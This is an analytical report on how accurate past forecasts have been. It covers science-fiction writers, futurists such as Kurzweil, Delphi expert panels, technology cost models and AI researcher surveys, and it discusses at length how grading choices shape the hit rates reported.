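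Karnofsky said he had no numerical standard for calling a record "fine". He read the predictions, considered how hard they seemed, and made a judgement that he expected others to dispute. He deliberately ignored how confident the writers had been. He thought past forecasters often presented interesting guesses with far too much certainty, but he considered this a separate failing from being unable to make interesting guesses with a reasonable chance of coming true.

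Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, disputed all this later in 2022, arguing that Karnofsky had repeatedly rounded up. Karnofsky excluded Arb's middle category, which combined near misses with predictions that were hard to interpret. Luu would exclude only the hard-to-interpret predictions and count near misses as misses. Arb published only the combined total for the category, so the hit rates under Luu's rule lie somewhere between the two columns in the first table of counts.

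Luu's other complaints were about predictions that Arb had marked as right. He thought some were not really predictions. One was that computers "may well" end up fostering human creativity to the full, which would not have been false if computers hadn't done so. Another was a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. Others were only claims that an existing trend would continue, for instance that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent. Arb's own notes support Luu in places. Arb gave Clarke full marks for saying that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, but commented that this was "almost too vague to mean anything".

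When Spicer tested the language model on one of Asimov's newspaper articles, its marks were generally harsher than Arb's, and he adjusted his instructions to bring them closer to Arb's. This fits what Luu suggested, though it is only one article.

These objections lower the three writers' hit rates, but the rates are still not terrible. Luu accepted that even after his corrections, the writers would score well above the professional futurists he had graded.

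Choosing writers for their fame as novelists is also a problem, because one whose picture of the future soon looked ridiculous might not have remained in science fiction's "Big Three". One reader of his article said that C. S. Lewis's space novels had suffered in this way. If readers drop writers whose futures age badly, the survivors will be better forecasters than the average novelist. Another reader pointed out that Asimov was hardly a random author, since he wrote a great deal about real science and television programmes often invited him to discuss the future. Both effects would make the three look better than ordinary people making quick forecasts. Nobody has measured how much better, which would require grading the predictions of science-fiction writers who were popular in 1960 and are now forgotten.

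### The futurists Luu graded

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so that he would not be choosing the forecasters himself. Few of them had made predictions that he could score. He found Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, mostly too vague, and much of what the designer Jacque Fresco predicted was still too far away to check. Luu calculated a usable hit rate for three people:

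| Forecaster | What Luu graded | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | 7% (4 of 59) |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Roughly the first half of a 1997 book | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | A 1998 book | 10% |

These rates are far below Arb's, but Luu and Arb graded differently, so the rates don't show that novelists are four or five times better at forecasting than futurists. Luu read every claim strictly as written and counted a device that arrived years late as a miss, which is a sensible way to grade a date. Arb was often grading statements that had no date of their own.

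Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly dull, such as that the economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants would be widely used by 2019. Some people defend him by arguing that bold predictions deserve credit even if they come true ten years late, but Luu replied that this defense works only if some of the bold predictions do come true.

### The people Luu remembered

Luu found no futurist with a good record, so he looked for contrasting examples from memory. One was Steve Yegge, a software engineer at Amazon and later Google, who published *Ten Predictions* about the computer industry in 2004. Luu could grade nine of them and gave Yegge 4.5 out of 9, or 50%. He thought a grader who gave credit for getting the direction right would award seven or eight.

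Yegge thought his readers had graded his predictions too generously, and he regraded them himself in 2015. He had predicted that databases built on a format called XML would overtake traditional relational databases by 2011. Other new kinds of database had caught up with relational ones by 2014 or 2015, and he gave himself 0.2 for that prediction. He gave himself full marks for predicting that someone would make a lot of money by hosting open-source web applications.

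Luu's other example with a clear score was the economist Bryan Caplan, who makes public bets and had won all 23 that had been settled.

Luu said that choosing people from memory could introduce bias, and the effect can be large. Suppose 200 engineers each publish ten predictions, and every prediction has a 50% chance of coming true. About 11 of the engineers will get eight or more right by luck alone, and anyone who later studies only those 11 will find some habit they share. Luu partly addressed this problem in Yegge's case by saying that Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him, often for the reasons Yegge had given. That makes pure luck less likely, but Luu was again relying on his informal impression.

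The comparison between Yegge and the futurists has other weaknesses. Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead within his own industry and predicted moderate changes, while Kurzweil and Kaku often looked 20 years ahead and predicted revolutionary ones. Luu answered that the futurists did much worse than 50% even on their shorter-range predictions, but that doesn't address the difference in boldness.

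Caplan's perfect record is a different kind of evidence, because he chooses what to bet on. He waits for someone to make an extreme claim and then bets against it, once offering odds of 100 to 1. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, and won because Britain didn't leave until the end of that month. Metaculus, which hosts forecasts on Caplan's bets, describes his winning streak as unbroken "for now".

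A forecaster who always bets against dramatic change will be right very often while technology is changing slowly, but will miss the exceptions. Caplan took this approach in *AI Bet!* after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics midterms. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised, and bet that AI would not do well on his exams by January 2029. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, took the other side. On the prediction-market page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, traders gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning.

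Counting wins also doesn't always show who made the better forecast. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet in which Karnofsky wins $5,000 from Caplan if, in any year through 2044, the world economy is at least four times as large as in 2024 or no more than half as large. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even on average if the chance of either outcome is one in six. If the true chance were 30%, he would be right to take the bet but would still probably lose, adding another win to Caplan's record.

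### Ray Kurzweil under different graders

Kurzweil is the only forecaster here whose predictions several independent groups have graded. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009 and 2019 in great detail.

Kurzweil graded the first set himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), going through the book subject by subject. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he judged 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially" correct, or 94% in total. He also claimed that 127 of a larger set of 147 predictions were correct, which is the source of the often repeated figure of 86%.

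Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI predictions, wanted graders with less at stake, so for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) he divided Kurzweil's 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Nine people did so, and 42% of their grades were true or weakly true, while 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, graded more harshly, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

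Armstrong considered even 30% far better than chance because the predictions were so specific. Readers asked how he knew what chance would produce, but they did not get a figure.

How Armstrong split the text into predictions affected Kurzweil's score. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Someone who predicted only that local roads would stay the same would have scored the same hit. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be basically right, put Kurzweil's hit rate at only 10% to 20%.

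Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 graders. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* were to ignore how trivial a prediction was ("People will breath oxygen" would count as true) and to ignore the effects of COVID-19, which had suddenly made remote meetings and classes normal. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the totals as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The graders unanimously rejected five predictions, several of them about virtual reality, and gave their best average mark to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue.

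| Who graded | What they graded | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% of grades |
| Youtopia volunteers | The statements about 2009 | 30% of grades |
| Armstrong's later volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% of grades |
| Luu | 59 predictions for various years | 7% |

The table does not isolate the graders' effect, because the sets of predictions differ. But it suggests that a futurist's hit rate means little without knowing who calculated it and how.

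### Were the 2019 totals misread?

For the 2019 results, Armstrong pooled all 3,078 individual grades, and 52% of them were "false". This is not the share of predictions that the graders as a group considered false. Luu argued that many people, including Karnofsky, had misunderstood the results. Karnofsky wrote that 52% of the predictions were flatly false, and Slashdot described the figures the same way.

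Luu reached a verdict on each prediction by averaging its grades, with 1 for true and 5 for false, and rounding to the nearest whole number. Only 3 of the 105 predictions counted as true under this method, about 3% instead of 12%.

*Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the calculation in several ways. Three predictions count as true if the average grade must be below 1.5, six if the median grade must be "true", and 14 if the most common grade must be "true". Those 14 are 13% of the predictions, close to the total that Luu said people should not use.

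The results differ because a few dissenting grades can change an average a lot. Suppose seven graders mark a prediction true (1) and three mark it weakly false (4). The average is (7 × 1 + 3 × 4)/10 = 1.9, which rounds to "weakly true", even though most graders chose "true". The most common grade for the prediction about cochlear implants was also "true", but its average was about 2.5, probably because graders disagreed about what "very effective" and "widely used" meant.

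Averaging moves verdicts at both extremes towards the middle. Under Luu's own method, 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) are false, much lower than the 52% Karnofsky quoted. Luu is right that Karnofsky misdescribed the totals, but Luu's 3% comes from a strict reading of the data, which is not the only correct one.

Luu also complained that graders had skipped predictions as they pleased, but this seems to have made little difference. Of the 34 graders, 24 marked every statement. Armstrong found that leaving out the four with gaps in their answers changed nothing at the precision he reported, and the counts in the LessWrong post were identical after nine were removed. The 2009 grades are less reliable because there were so few graders, although Armstrong gave each of them the statements in a different random order so that they would not all concentrate on the same ones.

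### Does knowing the subject explain who did well?

Luu thought Yegge predicted well because he understood the software industry in depth and saw a great deal of information about it at work. The futurists, who predicted badly, had what Luu called a "cocktail party" understanding of their subjects and applied one or two big ideas to everything. Kurzweil, for example, assumed that nearly everything would improve exponentially. Luu recalled that even undergraduate courses at the time taught that the speed of computer chips would soon stop growing as it had.

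If Luu is right, a quick forecast can be good as long as the forecaster already knows the subject, and that knowledge may matter more than the time spent on the forecast. Yegge worked quickly, starting with only his first prediction in mind and adding the others as they occurred to him. Kaku said he had interviewed more than 150 scientists over ten years, but Luu rated his accuracy at 3%.

In other cases, expertise and accuracy were less closely linked. Steve Ballmer ran Microsoft and had excellent information about the computer industry, yet he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. Luu acknowledged this example and concluded that good information doesn't guarantee good predictions. Caplan has won bets on many subjects without being an expert in most of them. Luu also picked Yegge partly because he remembered him as accurate, so we can't tell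 from this sample how many equally knowledgeable engineers made poor predictions.

*Hall of Fame*, a page on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's website, has the same limitation on a larger scale. It ranks people who commented on the technology forum Hacker News in December 2015, using a language model's grades for how well each comment anticipated the next ten years. The top commenter averaged 3.83, an A minus, over 25 grades. The highest marks went to brief technical remarks, such as a comment on the limits of a programming language. Quick forecasts by well-informed people can therefore be very good. But someone will always come top in a ranking by results, and the ranking does not show how often well-informed people are wrong.

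A fairer comparison uses one forecaster's predictions on two kinds of question. Clarke knew a great deal about rockets, and in 1950 he correctly predicted that their exhaust could eventually reach about 4 to 4.5 kilometres per second. In 1949 he also predicted that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. His technical knowledge helped less with the Mars prediction, which depended on how much governments would pay to explore the planet and how soon.

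Arb's counts show a similar difference for all three writers. Subtracting the technology-only predictions from the totals leaves those about technology's effects on the economy and culture:

| Writer | Hit rate on technology alone | Hit rate on economic and cultural effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |

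Luke Muehlhauser had earlier formed much the same impression from reading old predictions and histories of technology. In a short 2014 post, *Futurism's Track Record*, he wrote that futurists had been far better than educated opinion at judging what would eventually be feasible, but were often too optimistic about when. He also thought they had shown little ability to predict social consequences or which inventions would make commercial sense. He described these as impressions and said that a proper survey would be expensive.

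Kurzweil's admirers similarly argue that he was right about what would happen and wrong only about when. One reader noted in 2020 that several of his software predictions, including those about speech recognition and translation apps, had come true only in the previous few years. His prediction that computer chips would use carbon nanotubes was still nowhere near coming true. Armstrong cautioned that technologies usually persist once they exist, so almost any futurist's hit rate will rise if the grader ignores the dates and waits long enough.

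## How accurate are expert forecasts of technologies other than AI?

Experts have used structured methods to forecast developments in medicine, weapons, energy and computing since the 1960s, and the dates given in many of those forecasts have now passed. In most reviews, between 45% and 80% of the forecast developments had happened, at least in part, by the time of the review. The forecast dates were much less accurate. In the one large review that counted a forecast as correct only if it got the year roughly right, only 14% to 39% were correct, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made.

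### How a Delphi study works

The best-known form of expert elicitation is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed to avoid the problems of face-to-face meetings. In a meeting, the loudest voice may win, and people dislike abandoning an opinion in front of their colleagues (Gordon 2016, *The Delphi Method*).

Gordon illustrates the procedure with a forecast of when people will land on Mars. The organisers recruit a panel, typically of 15 to 35 people, and don't tell the members who else is on it. In the first questionnaire, each member names a date. In the second, the organisers show everyone the range of dates and ask those at the extremes to reconsider and give their reasons. Someone with a late date might argue that robots can do anything a human could do there. In the third, the organisers share these reasons without names, along with the group's new date, and members can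 revise their estimates or rebut the arguments. In the fourth, members can revise their estimates one last time.

Gordon and Helmer published the first Delphi study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, in 1964. They wanted to replace "casual guess with the controlled use of intuitive expertise". They approached about 150 people and 82 took part, half of them RAND staff or consultants. The others included Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels each answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, on subjects from automation to the prevention of war. The science panel's 31 possible breakthroughs, ordered by expected date, ran from cheap desalination to telepathy.

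The first questionnaire asked the science panel only for ideas, so the dates begin with the second. For two of the breakthroughs, these were the median years, with the range covering the middle half of the answers:

| Breakthrough | Second questionnaire | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread use of drugs to change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

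The ranges narrowed, but closer agreement doesn't mean the forecasts became more accurate, and the median for the drugs moved by 67 years in two rounds. Gordon and Helmer also reworded the questions during the study, and the panel's membership changed, so they could only guess why the answers converged.

Extra rounds usually change less than this. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that a second round of a Japanese survey moved the expected date two or three years later for about a fifth of the topics and narrowed the spread of answers for about half. There is some evidence that such revisions help, since Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* reported that accuracy rose from round to round where researchers could check the answers. But RAND's experiments used easily verified facts, and dating an invention decades ahead is a different task.

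### How the Delphi forecasts turned out

Gordon later reviewed the 1964 forecasts and counted oral contraceptives, organ transplants, automatic translation, central data banks and more reliable weather forecasts among the hits. The big misses included fusion power, general immunisation against disease and a crewed landing on Mars. He was judging his own study, and he neither calculated a hit rate nor compared the forecast dates with the actual ones. Muehlhauser used two of the hits, the weather forecasts and central data banks, as examples of forecasts too vague to score.

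Japan has more systematic evidence. Its government has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971 on hundreds of possible developments over the following 30 years. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes how panels of experts checked the first five surveys, which covered between 644 and 1,149 topics each. The panels judged that about 70% of the topics had come true, but this includes topics that had come true only in part. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) separates the two groups, using assessments made about 20 years after each survey:

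| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

These experts' hit rate was 10% to 28% if only full realisation counts, and 64% to 84% by a lenient standard. Later surveys included more topics in basic science, and some topics in every survey were not yet due after 20 years, so the decline in the first column doesn't necessarily mean that the experts got worse.

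The panels did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because the actual year was often hard to determine. Individual cases show how large the errors could be. In the survey published in 1997, experts expected scientists to clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015, but the announcement of Dolly the sheep came just after they had filled in the questionnaire. Yokoo sees this as a typical weakness of the method, since a median hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming. Experts also expected some advances too early, such as stopping cancers from spreading. They postponed the expected date in survey after survey, and in the ninth they expected a suitable drug by 2023.

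One small medical study did measure errors in years. In 1987, 50 professionals forecast 31 developments in cognitive rehabilitation, which helps people recover mental abilities after a brain injury. Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, found that the panel correctly predicted whether a development would happen about 80% of the time, and that its dates were accurate to within one to five years. That is impressive for such long-range forecasts, but some of the actual dates came from the memories of 12 practitioners, which may be unreliable. The panel also predicted too many developments that never happened.

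Other Delphi studies did worse. Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes how researchers went back to the contributors to a 1969 forecast. Its predictions had been too optimistic, and many contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### What larger reviews found

In 1976 George Wise sorted many old predictions, made by various methods, into 18 fields. According to the textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology*, in *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, the hit rate in the median field was 45%, with rates ranging from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials.

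The most famous list of forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. They named 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright published grades from eight experts, who rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" down to "What?". About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average grade was at least "Okay", the second best. The experts gave some of their best grades to the business use of computers and some of their worst to human hibernation.

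Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considered Kahn and Wiener hugely overconfident. They had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 less likely innovations separately, with odds of up to five to one in favour, so they must have thought each of the main 100 was more than 83% likely. For comparison, when untrained people say they are 90% sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions, they are right 70% to 80% of the time. Muehlhauser couldn't say how good Kahn and Wiener's 45% hit rate was, because nobody had polled other people on the same list in 1967.

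Forecasts of military technology were much more accurate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 forecasts, nearly all for the year 2020, from five works published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76.

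This was a generous test of timing. A technology passed if a finished and tested system existed in any developed country, even if no army used it. It also passed if it arrived much earlier than forecast, so a weapon forecast for 2020 but already on sale in 2001 would have counted as a complete success. The list includes opposing forecasts about electromagnetic guns, one that they would be on aircraft and the other that they would not be available. The average covers the whole collection, so any one author may have done much better or worse.

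Kott and Perconti contrast their 0.76 with the results of *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), which checked the timing of forecasts. It counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. For forecasts made in 2000, the window was 2007 to 2013 for an event predicted for 2010, and 2014 to 2026 for one predicted for 2020. About 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, despite their wider windows.

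Fye and colleagues compared nine features of the forecasts, and only the horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, but the events that experts forecast were the most likely to happen at all. Across the whole collection, forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early. But the error can't be measured for events that still haven't happened, so this comparison may leave out some of the most optimistic forecasts.

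Commercial success is an even harder test. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* looked at 40 technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had picked as breakthroughs and found that only four had reached more than $10 billion in sales 10 to 15 years later. Many useful technologies would not reach that level of sales.

Forecasts about computing and information are the most accurate in nearly all of these reviews. Albright's experts judged about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications to be correct, and less than about half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright suggested that by 1967 computers were already improving and getting cheaper along steady trends. If so, some of the forecasters' success may have come from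 extending those trends, which non-experts could also have done.

### Did experts beat a trend line?

Energy costs are a good way to check, because researchers can compare experts with simple formulas on the same outcomes. The two main formulas are Wright's law and Moore's law. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

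*C* = *C*₀ (*X*/*X*₀)^(−*b*)

Here *X* is the total made so far, *C* is the cost of one unit, and *C*₀ and *X*₀ are the starting values. Suppose each doubling of the total cuts the cost of a solar panel by 20%, which makes *b* about 0.32. If the total grows from 1,000 panels to 8,000, it doubles three times, and the cost of a panel falls from $100 to about $51. In the general form of Moore's law, cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each year. If total production also grows by a fixed percentage each year, the two formulas give the same forecast.

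Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used data on 62 technologies to test six formulas for forecasting costs. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, used it to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, followed closely by Moore's law.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares models based on these two laws with expert elicitations for six energy technologies. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of each forecast should contain the true cost nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according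 to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, a climate research centre involved in the work.

Experts and models both underestimated progress in five of the six technologies, with median forecasts higher than the actual cost. Meng and her co-authors warn against concluding that models are generally better than experts. They compared forecasts for only six technologies, over at most ten years, and the costs of energy technologies tend to move together. One unexpected change, such as stronger government support for clean energy, could have made several forecasts wrong at once.

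The drop in wind power costs was a particularly large surprise to experts. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* describes surveys of wind experts in 2015 and 2020. Experts in the 2020 survey expected future costs to be about half what the 2015 survey had predicted. Extending the long-term cost trend would have missed this drop too. Berkeley Lab researchers estimated that each doubling of onshore wind capacity had recently cut its cost by 35% to 46%, two to four times the long-term rate.

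The experts may be cautious partly because they fear ridicule. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar power has already had one.

Formulas can fail because experience doesn't always make a technology cheaper. The cost of nuclear reactors, for example, has risen worldwide as countries have built more of them, according to *The structure of technological learning* (2026). A new technology also has no trend to extend. In 2024, Sievert and colleagues dealt with the lack of a trend by asking experts about the technology instead of its price. The experts rated how complex each component was and how much each site would need its own design. The researchers then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When they tested this method on solar panels,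 onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs 83% to 100% of the time, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026).

### Why experts' ranges are too narrow

When experts give a 90% range for a technology's future cost, the actual cost falls outside it much more often than the one time in ten that the range implies. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that by 2019 solar power already cost less than the lowest figures experts had given for 2030. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, which pools 16 elicitations with 169 experts on five energy technologies, describes overconfidence as persistent.

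Savage and her colleagues think technical experts give too little attention to what happens outside the laboratory. An engineer who knows how a solar cell might improve may not consider that a foreign government could subsidise factories, or that a trade dispute could close a market.

One proposed way to improve technical experts' forecasts is to involve people who study public policy and how technologies spread. The technical experts first judge how the technology could develop. The policy and adoption experts then consider what could speed it up or hold it back, and the technical experts reconsider their forecasts. The groups can repeat this exchange several times. The procedure is designed to give the technical experts knowledge they lack, whereas specialists on a Delphi panel often hear mainly from other specialists.

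Savage and her colleagues ran a pilot study of one part of this idea. Forecasters who read briefing notes on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who had no help. Wider ranges will contain the true cost of solar power more often, but they can also be too wide to be useful. The pilot is therefore better evidence that forecasters overlook these factors than that briefing notes improve their forecasts, which still needs to be tested against actual costs.

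### Would amateurs have done as well?

Most of these researchers didn't give amateurs the same questions, so their results can't show how much expertise or careful procedure improved accuracy. Kahn and Wiener scored 45%, almost the same as the 44% Asimov scored in Arb's grading, but the predictions and the grading were different.

Kott and Perconti came close to a fair comparison. The same scientists scored forecasts from five sources, including a novel, a magazine article, a think-tank report and a book based on its author's own analysis of the science. But Kott and Perconti declined to compare the authors, partly because a novelist is trying to entertain. The novelist was also an army intelligence officer, so he was not an amateur.

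The experts' advantage may not have been large. A later RAND critique of Delphi argued that panels of lay people often gave much the same answers as experts, and that organisers were accepting snap judgements on complex questions. Deep knowledge can also encourage optimism. *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of German and Austrian Delphi studies in which people who rated themselves the most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who said they knew somewhat less.

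The clearest comparison comes from outside technology. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, researchers asked British experts and members of the public the same four questions in 2020. The experts were more accurate than the public, but fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the ranges the experts had considered 75% likely. Even fewer fell inside the public's ranges. One group of amateurs who practise forecasting, on Metaculus, seemed to have outperformed specialists in modelling infectious disease, so the researchers did not conclude that experts would beat such amateurs.

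## How accurate have expert panels and superforecasters been about AI?

Most organised forecasts about AI are recent, but enough of them could be checked between 2022 and 2026 to show a pattern. AI researchers did fairly well on a set of milestones they had predicted in 2016. Since about 2021, both researchers and superforecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it has, and superforecasters have usually been further off. These results cover test scores, company revenue and particular feats. Nobody can yet score forecasts of when machines will outdo people at everything, which attract the most attention.

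### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace's team has surveyed authors from leading AI venues four times. The questions have stayed almost the same since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the rounds are easy to compare. The main forecast is the year by which there is an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people:

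| Round | Respondents | Year of even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The latest answers were more than 18 months old when the team published them in September 2026.

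AI Impacts explains that the organisers show most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents so that they can cover more subjects without making the survey longer. In the latest round they wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. Portfolio reports that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues the organisers draw on. That could affect the accuracy of the forecasts, since these researchers are the most likely to have seen the newest systems.

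The dates in the table can't be scored yet, but the changes in them are informative. The forecast of 2061 implied a 45-year wait when it was made. In late 2024, 37 of those years remained, but respondents expected a wait of only 18, which put their date about 19 years earlier. They could be wrong too, and they were mostly different people from the earlier respondents. Still, all three revisions moved the date earlier, as we would expect if researchers kept adjusting too little to the progress they had just seen.

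### What the wording effects say about the answers

Respondents in 2023 gave much later dates when they were asked how likely something was by a given year than when they were asked in what year it would reach a given probability. The 2016 survey had the same inconsistency. The median respondent said there would be a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task in 40 years, but the median answer was 30% when respondents were asked how likely this was within 40 years.

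The effect also appeared in questions about much smaller achievements. Respondents asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song said in ten years, but those asked how likely this was by the ten-year mark said only 27.5%. But in a comparison of ten of the 2016 milestones, fixing the years produced later forecasts for only five, earlier forecasts for two and no difference for three.

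The gap between tasks and occupations is even larger. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every occupation by 2164. That date fell to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the latest round, which is still 56 years later than the date for every task. Anyone who accepts both of the latest dates has to explain what human workers could still do better than machines between 2042 and 2098.

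In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents really expected people to have such machines and then "effectively sit on that for several generations" while the machines did AI research better than humans. It seemed to thezvi that respondents were choosing not to think too hard about the question.

The organisers randomly assign different versions of the questions to different people, so the inconsistency doesn't prove that any one researcher was confused. But random samples of people with settled views should give roughly matching answers. When a change of wording moves the result by half a century, many respondents probably had no date in mind before they opened the survey and based their answers partly on the wording.

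Grace, of AI Impacts, sees little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable, and thinks they are often a better reason to begin a more dedicated analysis than to act on the exact numbers. She defends collecting them, arguing that policymakers have to bet on some view of the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

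### How the 2016 milestones turned out

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Respondents estimated how many years it would take for each one to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

In February 2023 a researcher checked which milestones AI had publicly reached. Allowing for the extra year in the definition, that tested forecasts about the first five and a half years. These are six of the median forecasts:

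| Milestone | Years to a 10% chance | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Beat people at Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | No |
| Write good Python code | 3 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended questions well | 5 | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| Generate and prove top theorems | 10 | 50 | 90 | No |

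The grader judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. To test whether the experts had been too optimistic or too pessimistic, the grader rescored the forecasts with different timelines. The score worsened to 0.26 when the forecasts were made one and a half times slower, and to 0.29 when they were made one and a half times faster. Randomly swapping the forecasts between milestones gave 0.31, so the experts also had some idea of which tasks would come first. Their main mistake about the order was to expect too much from robots and game-playing systems and too little from systems that write text and code.

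A score of 0.21 is only modestly better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. Someone who had said 31% for every milestone would also have scored about 0.21, because 31% of the milestones had happened. That is a demanding baseline, since nobody could have known the figure in 2016. The scoring method was also a little harsh. If respondents gave a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, the grader treated their forecast for five and a half years as 10%, although a smooth curve between the two points would have given a higher figure.

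Other people disputed several of the grades. The grader first accepted that AI had beaten the best players at the video game StarCraft II, then reversed this verdict after a reader pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the champions. After another objection, the grader also decided that AI could now explain its moves in a game. These two changes moved the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21.

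A third change would have had an even larger effect. The grader first found no good evidence that a chatbot could get high marks for a high-school essay, then concluded that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot could, but had come out slightly too late to count. Counting it would have raised the score to 0.24, so three disputed verdicts out of 32 make the difference between a respectable score and one almost as bad as always answering 50%.

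The experts gave AI a 90% chance of beating people at Angry Birds within six years, and the grader marked the milestone as not reached. But the experts had been told to ignore whether anyone would choose to pursue it, and no leading laboratory seems to have tried very hard, so they may well have been right.

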